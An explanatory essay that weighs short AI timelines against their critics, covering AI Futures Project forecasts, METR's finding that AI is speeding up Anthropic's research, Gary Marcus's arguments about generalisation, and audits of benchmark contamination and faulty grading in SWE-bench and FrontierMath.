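# Critiques of short AI timelines: benchmarks, real-world capability and sceptical forecasts

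## What are short AI timelines, and what evidence do they rest on?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most or all intellectual tasks. A short timeline puts AGI, or AI able to automate AI research, within about five years. Researchers have made confident predictions since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its pioneers, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which proved wrong. Experts later grew more cautious. In four polls from 2012 and 2013, the median date for an even chance of AGI fell between 2040 and 2050. As of late 2026, a number of forecasters and some heads of AI laboratories give dates of 2027 or 2028.

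Definitions of AGI differ, and a date means little without one. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, avoids some of the vagueness by defining milestones by what a company would choose. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Its "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. In the charts of its August 2026 forecast, the group used "AGI" for something stronger still, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it calls "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI).

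Much of the evidence for short timelines comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some benchmarks pose questions, while others test agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit, summarises agents' results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

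### Who expects AGI soon

The best-known short timeline is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) during 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note to clarify the title: 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the scenario's pace was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

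The group has revised its dates several times since. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The newest forecast, dated 10 November 2026, gives much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the author. Until then, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a delay caused by a company or government pause would not count against it.

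Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January 2026 he published an essay arguing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, that AI "better than humans at essentially everything" was coming soon and that world-transforming AI could be two years away. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described models progressing from the level of a smart high-school student to that of PhDs and professionals, within a year or two of the schedule he had expected. By September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he was calling that growth a warning sign and a reason to slow down.

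His co-founder Jack Clark forecasts recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Clark used to think 2028 was the more likely year for this to become possible, but now thinks 2027 is, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026).

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend). The company says it is "making strong progress" toward this target, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported in November 2026. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast because it mostly shows where a company is putting its effort. This target falls short of AGI, but reaching it would meet the other half of the definition of a short timeline.

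Some people take 2027 seriously without thinking it the most likely outcome. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### The measurements behind the dates

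Statements from Anthropic and OpenAI would be weak evidence on their own, because both companies sell the technology and Anthropic spent the autumn preparing to list on the stock market. This is partly why METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, influenced forecasters so much. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their new dates. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that AI's own help with the research probably accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

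The table sets out this finding and three others that anyone arguing for a longer timeline has to explain.

| Measure | What happened, and when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks | Top score of 161 in August 2026, rising 15 points a year | AI Futures Project |
| Anthropic's internal version of the same index | Since October 2025, growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express, quoting METR |
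| TasteVal, a benchmark of judgement in designing and reading AI experiments | Score doubling about every three months since December 2025; the best model now beats the human experts' baseline | NDTV |
| Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | 1.25x in September 2025, 4x in April 2026, about 12x in October 2026 | AI Futures Project and The Indian Express |

An index point has no natural meaning, but as a rough conversion, AI Futures Project says the leading AI company's annual revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points. TasteVal has only eight tasks and 24 human experts, and it doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, which is arguably the larger part of scientific judgement. The employees' estimates are the least reliable of these numbers, because they come from surveys and informal polls that used different samples and different kinds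 of average, and because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

METR's estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. In the same statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much". There is therefore good evidence of a speed-up, but much weaker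 evidence of its size.

### From scores to a forecast

Getting from figures like these to a date for AGI takes four steps, and a critic can deny any one of them while granting the others:

1. Scores measure ability. A model that does well on a programming benchmark is good at programming.
2. Ability on tests carries over to real work, where instructions are vague and nobody has written a scoring rule.
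3. The trend continues for as long as the forecast needs it to.
4. AI then speeds up AI research, so that progress runs ahead of the old trend.

A high benchmark score shows ability only if the model did not see the answers in training and the tasks require the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Doubts about either condition also affect claims that rely on benchmarks indirectly. For instance, METR's estimate of a doubling (1.9x) is about AI speeding up research, but METR expresses it in points on an index of benchmarks. Anyone who rejects the index therefore needs other evidence to accept the 1.9x figure.

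A high test score doesn't always mean that an AI agent can produce usable work. In 2025 METR gave an agent a small set of real software tasks, and the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review (*june august 2025 progress report*, 2025). Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what current agents can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test scores and usable work still diverge. He suggests this is because benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over the messier ones found in ordinary jobs. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completes at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

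Even people with short timelines have doubted that the trend would hold. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected slower growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) and in the number of human researchers, and therefore slower progress, not counting any help from AI. Forecasts of 2027 and forecasts of the 2030s differ in large part over whether AI's help will outweigh that slowdown.

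*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out how AI would speed up its own development. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. She treats the capability of AI systems as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use it. If overall progress doubles in speed while compute grows no faster than before, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises her guess for today's increase in effective labour to around 10x.

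That is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report, although both numbers are uncertain enough that the agreement might be luck. If better AI keeps making researchers faster, and faster researchers keep making better AI, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period. The analysis of bottlenecks is the part a sceptic would most want to read, but Anthropic redacted it, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

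Anthropic treats such an acceleration as a real possibility. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra reports that the company wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and she reads METR's evidence as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded, finding it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Companies have reason to list every conceivable risk in a share filing, so I read the filing's wording as a sign that Anthropic could not rule out meeting the threshold.

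Not every short timeline needs all four steps. Lifland and colleagues find that if the recent pace continues with no further acceleration, a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by the end of 2027. Other forecasts rely less on benchmarks. In August, AI Futures Project began estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive partly from company revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It made the change because time horizons have "huge weaknesses", chiefly that nobody knows what horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. The old and new methods gave similar dates. A critic who discredits benchmarks therefore still has to address the uplift figures, though these rest heavily on surveys of employees who, the forecasters themselves suspect, overestimate their gains.

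### Three different sceptical claims

People who doubt short timelines may be saying that AGI is far off, that benchmarks mislead, or that AI's effects on the economy will be slow, and none of these claims entails another. Amodei expects powerful AI within a few years but also expects the physical world to constrain it. *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him as saying that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". A drug designed by AI in an afternoon would still need to go through clinical trials. The AI Futures Project distrusts time horizons as a guide to dates, yet has some of the shortest published timelines. Naam thinks benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do at work, but he calls its real-world capabilities impressive. Someone who accepts every benchmark score at face value can still think AGI is decades away if they expect the trend to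 flatten first.

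## What do Gary Marcus and other critics of short timelines argue?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of short timelines. He also founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. His main objection concerns neural networks in general and predates ChatGPT by more than two decades. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength (the "weight") of each connection. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn this way from enormous amounts of text.

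Marcus has put the argument in many ways over the years, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Neural networks generalise well to cases near their training data and badly to cases far from it.
2. Scaling, which means building bigger networks and training them with more data and computing power, has not removed this weakness.
3. General intelligence requires reliable generalisation to unfamiliar cases.
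4. So scaling alone will not soon produce AGI.

### The even-number experiment

The argument began in a dispute about children's grammar. Some psychologists thought a network could learn the English past tense from examples, without anything resembling a rule. Marcus thought people have rules that work on any verb, including one they have just heard for the first time. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) illustrated the point by giving the pairs 2 and 2, 4 and 4, 6 and 6, and 8 and 8, then asking what goes with 7. A person says 7, but the examples fit equally well with a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers, which gives 6.

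In an interview with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus recalls training the small neural networks of the day to copy even numbers written in binary. They could copy even numbers they had not seen before, but they failed systematically on odd ones.

The reason lies in the training method. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so the input unit for the last digit is off in every training example. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, changes each weight by an amount

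Δw = η · δ · x

where x is the activity of the unit feeding the connection, δ is the error signal and η sets the size of the step. If x is always 0, the weight never moves from its random starting value. Meanwhile the output unit for the last digit learns to answer 0 every time. Shown 1111 (fifteen), such a network tends to answer 1110 (fourteen). A person sees that the other digits are being copied and copies the last one too, but the network learns each output digit more or less separately.

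Marcus called the region covered by the training inputs the "training space", and argued that the two most popular kinds of network could not learn to extend a rule beyond it. He granted that weights that would copy odd numbers exist, so the limit is on what training finds rather than on what a network can represent. He also exempted networks whose design includes symbol manipulation, meaning operations on variables that work for any value. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that an account of the human mind needs both networks and symbols.

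Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules, but McClelland and Plaut replied that the infants might only be picking up statistical regularities. If so, people differ less from neural networks than Marcus supposed.

### From small networks to scaling

By 2018, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, dominated AI. Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* that the technique "may well be approaching a wall". He extended this argument to scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models improve predictably as they grow. Marcus answered that the models were getting better at predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension, and that "scaling laws" are observed regularities that could stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably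 had. He also cited early results in which models larger than GPT-3 were more fluent but no more truthful and no better at common sense.

His best example in the essay was a contest to write programs that play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new dungeon each time. A program that used only hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. Memorising moves doesn't help in NetHack, so the contest was a fair test of coping with novelty, but it tells us little about LLMs because it didn't test them.

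Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, claimed that events had proved him right. Elon Musk's company had trained Grok 3 with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, yet its output still included a nonexistent earthquake in Montana, and it could not label the parts of a bicycle. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had also said that scaling laws are not physical laws. The laboratories had by then turned to test-time compute, which gives a model longer to work on each answer. Marcus expected this to help mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate huge numbers of problems with checkable answers, and much less in the open-ended world. Naam's complaint about tidy benchmarks relies on the same distinction.

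Later that year Marcus gave a keynote at the Royal Society in London. R&D World reported it alongside a claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company was 70% to 80% of the way to AGI. Marcus called GPT-5 "just okay". He also quoted Richard Sutton's praise for his arguments about the limitations of LLMs. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" had made the classic case for relying on computing power.

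Marcus's most direct attack on short timelines is a list of LLM weaknesses that he drafted in summer 2025 and published the following year in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He wrote that forecasts of AGI within two to three years fail "the sniff test". According to his list, LLMs made mistakes in telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. They also hallucinated (asserted falsehoods fluently), reasoned badly about causes and could not judge how likely their own beliefs were to be true. He argued that nobody had a principled fix for any of these problems, so it was absurd to expect fixes for all of them within 24 to 36 months.

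But a short timeline doesn't require all of these problems to be fixed. A system could misread clocks and lose at chess to a 1970s games console (another of his examples) and still be good enough at machine-learning research to speed it up a lot. Brockman himself expects AGI to be "jagged", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. The list has also dated quickly in the area that matters most to these forecasts. In the draft, Marcus saw no sign of AI outcompeting scientists or technologists except in menial work such as autocompleting code, but by April 2026 he was calling a coding agent possibly game-changing.

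### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego claimed that AGI had already arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They see no reason to require a machine to know everything or always be right, since no human meets that standard.

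They sort the evidence into three levels, as Erika Johnson explains in the university's account of the essay:

- The lowest is adequate conversation. In a separate study at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans.
- Above that comes expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields.
- The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve.

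Chen and colleagues hold that current models reach the first two levels, and that this is more than we require of other people. They answer the usual objection that models hallucinate by noting that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Another usual objection is that models need far more examples than a child does. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

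Marcus and two co-authors replied in the same journal with *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term "AGI", which originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. They think high scores on known tasks don't establish this competence, partly because developers now train models on the tests themselves or on close imitations.

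They also argue that very different processes can produce the same output. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could then sort photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly. In an experiment involving Quattrociocchi, LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings.

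The news-rating experiment is the best evidence in the reply, since it found a difference that matters in practice but did not show in the final verdicts. The economic evidence is weaker. It includes studies from 2023 and a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, neither of which can show what the models of 2026 can do. The appeal to the original meaning is also weaker, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments. That definition is based on behaviour, so it would count any mechanism that achieved those goals.

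In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that good behaviour doesn't prove intelligence, and that what we know about how a system works is a legitimate part of the evidence. His example is a look-up table large enough to produce the right reply to anything typed at it, which nobody would call intelligent. In the same comments, Daniel Story points out an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They define AGI by what humans can do, but they dismiss the objection that humans can also control a body as human-centred bias.

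Most of this dispute has little bearing on forecast dates. An AI could meet the AI Futures Project's test for an Automated Coder without truly understanding code. How the AI works matters to such a forecast only where it predicts failures, such as overconfidence on thin evidence, which would be serious in a researcher. Chen and colleagues could also be right that today's models deserve the name AGI, but that wouldn't show when AI will replace AI researchers.

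Steven Pinker, who supervised Marcus's doctorate, is sceptical of AGI as a target. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, a debate about scaling, he says that people see progress towards AGI because the models astonish them, and that nobody has analysed what AGI would consist of. He admits that the models had refuted his intuitions about what a large network can do.

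### Do coding agents vindicate Marcus?

Marcus wants to keep neural networks but combine them with the symbol manipulation found in ordinary software, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Given x = y + 2, a program can compute x for any y, however unlike earlier values it is, a guarantee that the even-number networks lacked. His everyday example is Google's spelling correction, which learns from logs of users fixing their own typing errors but can also correct "cleopxjqco", which probably nobody had typed before, to "Cleopatra".

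In spring 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line file at its centre, much of it if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 deep. This was classical AI of the kind he had recommended for 25 years, and he concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". In a post on X, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code around the model. He has since claimed vindication from harnesses in general, meaning the software that gives models their tools, memory and instructions.

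The obvious objection is that a scaled-up model with tools is still a scaled-up model. Marcus made a similar claim about two earlier systems in *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, and an anonymous commenter in an online discussion of the piece called it a surrender. The commenter wrote that if letting an LLM run Python counts as a win for Marcus, then the big AI companies have been winning since 2022.

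It is mostly unfair to say that Marcus has changed his position. He wrote in 2018 that deep learning should be one tool among many, and his 2022 essay argued for hybrids at length. A better criticism is that "neurosymbolic" now covers almost anything. Every commercial LLM runs inside ordinary software, so by a loose enough definition, no purely neural LLM has ever been in commercial use.

His causal claim is also unproven. The leak shows that Claude Code contains a lot of symbolic code, but not how much of the agent's ability comes from that code. Testing this would require running an old model in the new harness and a new model in the old one, and Marcus reports no such comparison. Brockman has a product to sell, but he told an interviewer an anecdote in which the improvement came from the model instead. An OpenAI engineer could not get AI to do low-level systems work until a new version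 of the model took his design document, built the system and improved it until it was what he wanted.

### The Effective Altruism Forum essay

In a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a cognitive science researcher makes a different case against what the essay calls short-horizon views. The main target is "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year while AI's cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster. They concluded that total research effort will rise sharply once AI's contribution rivals that of humans.

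The essayist first objects to how MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI with human researchers. For AI, they multiply growth in training compute, in the compute used to run models, and in the efficiency of the methods, which gives about 25-fold growth a year. For humans, they count only the number of researchers, which leaves out the better computers and tools those researchers also get every year. The essayist adds that the three AI factors depend on each other, since investors would spend less on compute if the methods stopped improving.

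The second objection is that developers of AI benchmarks have done much less than psychologists who design intelligence tests to check that scores predict performance on other things. The essayist therefore sees no basis for generalising from tests of coding, mathematics and science questions to "basically every important cognitive domain". A third objection is that the practical effects of LLMs will arrive over decades, because the models are unreliable, organisations are slow and users need training.

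The essayist and Marcus largely agree about benchmarks. Both say that models often rely on superficial patterns and fail on altered versions of familiar problems. But the essayist offers no theory of why networks must fail in this way and favours no particular architecture, so the essayist's case is less ambitious and harder to refute with a single impressive system. If LLMs turned out to generalise well, Marcus's argument would fail, but the objection about counting human researchers would still stand.

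Replying in the comments, one of the two authors agreed that benchmark results don't necessarily carry over to real work, and said that short timelines looked less likely to him than they had six months or a year before. He also supported the sceptical side by noting that if AI makes the tasks that fill 20% of a researcher's time a thousand times faster, the researcher speeds up by no more than 25%, because the other 80% takes just as long. But he pointed out that the compute used to train models had already grown about a hundred-million-fold with the trends intact, and someone who knew only that would have little reason to expect them to break in the next few years. He added that he and his co-author had not been arguing for AGI by 2030.

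Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. The essayist saw the disappointing GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 models as possible signs of a slowdown, and cited a new mathematics task on which the best model scored 25% and the rest under 5%. Less than a year later, Chen and colleagues listed olympiad gold medals among models' achievements. The essayist also knew of no case in which LLMs had significantly accelerated any part of science, a position that is hard to maintain after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The points about counting researchers and validating tests don't depend on any particular model and still hold.

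### How far Marcus's argument reaches

The 1998 proof does not apply to LLMs in any simple way, because it concerns inputs that never varied in training, like the last digit of an even binary number. An LLM represents each word as a long list of numbers. Across trillions of words, every position in that list takes many values, so even a sentence on a wholly new subject probably falls inside the training space in the strict sense. LLMs also have a mechanism called attention, which moves information from one part of a text to another. This is at least a little like copying one variable into another, which Marcus listed among the operations a symbol-manipulating network would need. He noted in 2022 that the lists of numbers representing words resemble symbols, though he thinks the algebra is missing.

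For LLMs, the argument therefore rests on the observation that they do worse on unfamiliar problems, and no longer on a proof that they must. It then depends mostly on the premise that scaling has not removed this weakness. That premise could mean that each new model still makes strange mistakes, which even Brockman grants, or that the mistakes are not becoming rarer as models improve. Only the second would count strongly against a short timeline. A list of one model's blunders can't establish it, because that requires measuring error rates on unfamiliar problems across several generations of models.

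Since 2014 Marcus has proposed a test that could prove him wrong. An AI would have to watch a new film and explain why the characters act as they do, or why a line is funny, as reliably as an average person. The film has to be new because with an ordinary test it is very hard to say what counts as "far from the training data". Companies don't disclose what they train on, so a sceptic can attribute any success to a near-match in the data and take any failure as confirmation.

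If coding agents are neurosymbolic, as Marcus says of Claude Code, then the leading companies no longer rely on scaling alone, and a conclusion about scaling alone doesn't tell us how soon they will reach AGI. They may even have found one of the missing pieces. Marcus answers that hybrids are only the start, and that trustworthy AI also needs structured knowledge, better reasoning and models of how the world works. He expects these to arrive "in time", and has written that even 10 to 20 years would not be a long time to prepare.

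He expects a wait that long mostly by analogy with driverless cars, which could get around Menlo Park in California a decade ago but still haven't driven through a winter in Buffalo. He says the last stretch of an AI problem is always the hard one. That may well be true of driving, where one error can kill, but in AI research a failed experiment usually just uses up some computing time, and the developer can run it again.

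## Do benchmark scores measure the ability they are named after?

Forecasts based on benchmark scores first assume that the scores measure ability, and this assumption can fail in four common ways. The model's training data may contain the test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. The developer may have trained the model on similar tasks, which can raise its score more than its wider skill. The questions or the grading may be faulty. Finally, even a well-made test may cover only a small part of the ability it is named after, which is a failure of construct validity. Contamination and targeted training make a model look better than it is, but faulty grading can raise or lower its score.

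### Contamination

Many benchmarks are published online with their answers, and developers collect training text from the web. A model trained on an answer may reproduce it, and an automatic grader can't tell recall from reasoning. Comparing a model's results on questions published before and after its training data ends can reveal this problem. Roig (2025) recounts in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this comparison for GPT-4 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved problems rated easy that were added before 5 September 2021, but solved none with the same rating that were added after that date. The most likely explanation is that it remembered the earlier ones.

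A similar question applies to GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, which a model could have read about in training. noze's account is secondhand, and the rebuilt version may also be harder, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of contamination.

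### SWE-bench and its audits

The best evidence on contamination and faulty grading comes from SWE-bench, which became a standard test of AI programming after its release in 2023. Each task starts from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects, for which a human programmer has already written a fix. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and checks whether the change fixes the problem, while the second already passes and checks that the change broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

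These tests are a weak point because programmers wrote them alongside the human fix to check that particular change, and had no reason to make them accept every other correct solution. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the bad tasks by having three expert software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. It published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 progress on this set had slowed, with the top score going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. For the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers check each one. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks, mostly of two kinds:

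- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions over unstated details. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered more than the task did. One human fix repaired three separate bugs in a mathematical function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

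The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI checked, which it chose because models found them hard. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every sound task but never guessed the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. The flawed grading therefore made the slowdown in scores a misleading sign that AI programming had stalled.

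Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required adding a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the parameter's appearance in about version 4.1 of Django, the software in question.

The two problems make each other worse. Skill isn't enough to pass a task that requires an unguessable function name, but a model can pass by remembering the solution. The hardest part of the benchmark had therefore partly become a test of what was in each model's training data. The 31 tasks are worth about 6 points, roughly the size of the six-month rise, although OpenAI doesn't show that the rise came from them.

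OpenAI also had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID and produced details of the bug report and the exact change that fixed the bug. This is good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, because it competes on this benchmark, but it published its examples and counted its own model among the contaminated ones.

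OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, where it had found much less contamination. It dropped that recommendation about five months later. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. AI agents, with a human check, found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249 in a separate review. Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers picked insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

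If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves only the sound ones can score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 10 points must have come from tasks that OpenAI calls broken. The model might have guessed hidden requirements, remembered the original fixes or passed lenient tests with incomplete work. Some of the "broken" tasks may also be fair enough for a good programmer to pass. A sceptic can attribute at most 30 of the 57 points gained over those eight months to broken tasks, so models gained at least 27 points on tasks with no known fault.

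### Practising for the test

Training a model on tasks that resemble a test is legitimate, much like a student working through past exam papers. The student learns some of the subject, but also learns the format and the kinds of question that come up. AI developers can do this kind of training on a huge scale in the fields with checkable answers that Marcus singled out, so a model's score may overstate its ability on less familiar work.

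Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this effect in older, openly available models. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, so much of the apparent progress had come from training on such questions. Nobody outside the companies can run the same experiment on today's leading models, because it requires retraining them.

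Outsiders can look for scores that don't fit a model's results elsewhere. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their other scores predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images. Optimising for code can be real progress if it makes a model better at the coding work Anthropic's customers want help with. A score is inflated only to the extent that the gain doesn't carry over to similar tasks outside the test.

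### FrontierMath

FrontierMath should be much harder to contaminate, because its problems are new and nearly all unpublished. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, developed it with more than 60 mathematicians and released it in November 2024, when the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Most of the contributors to Tier 4 were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a piece of research and condensed it into one question with an answer that a program can check.

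The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at its launch was about 5%. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Epoch AI once said on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

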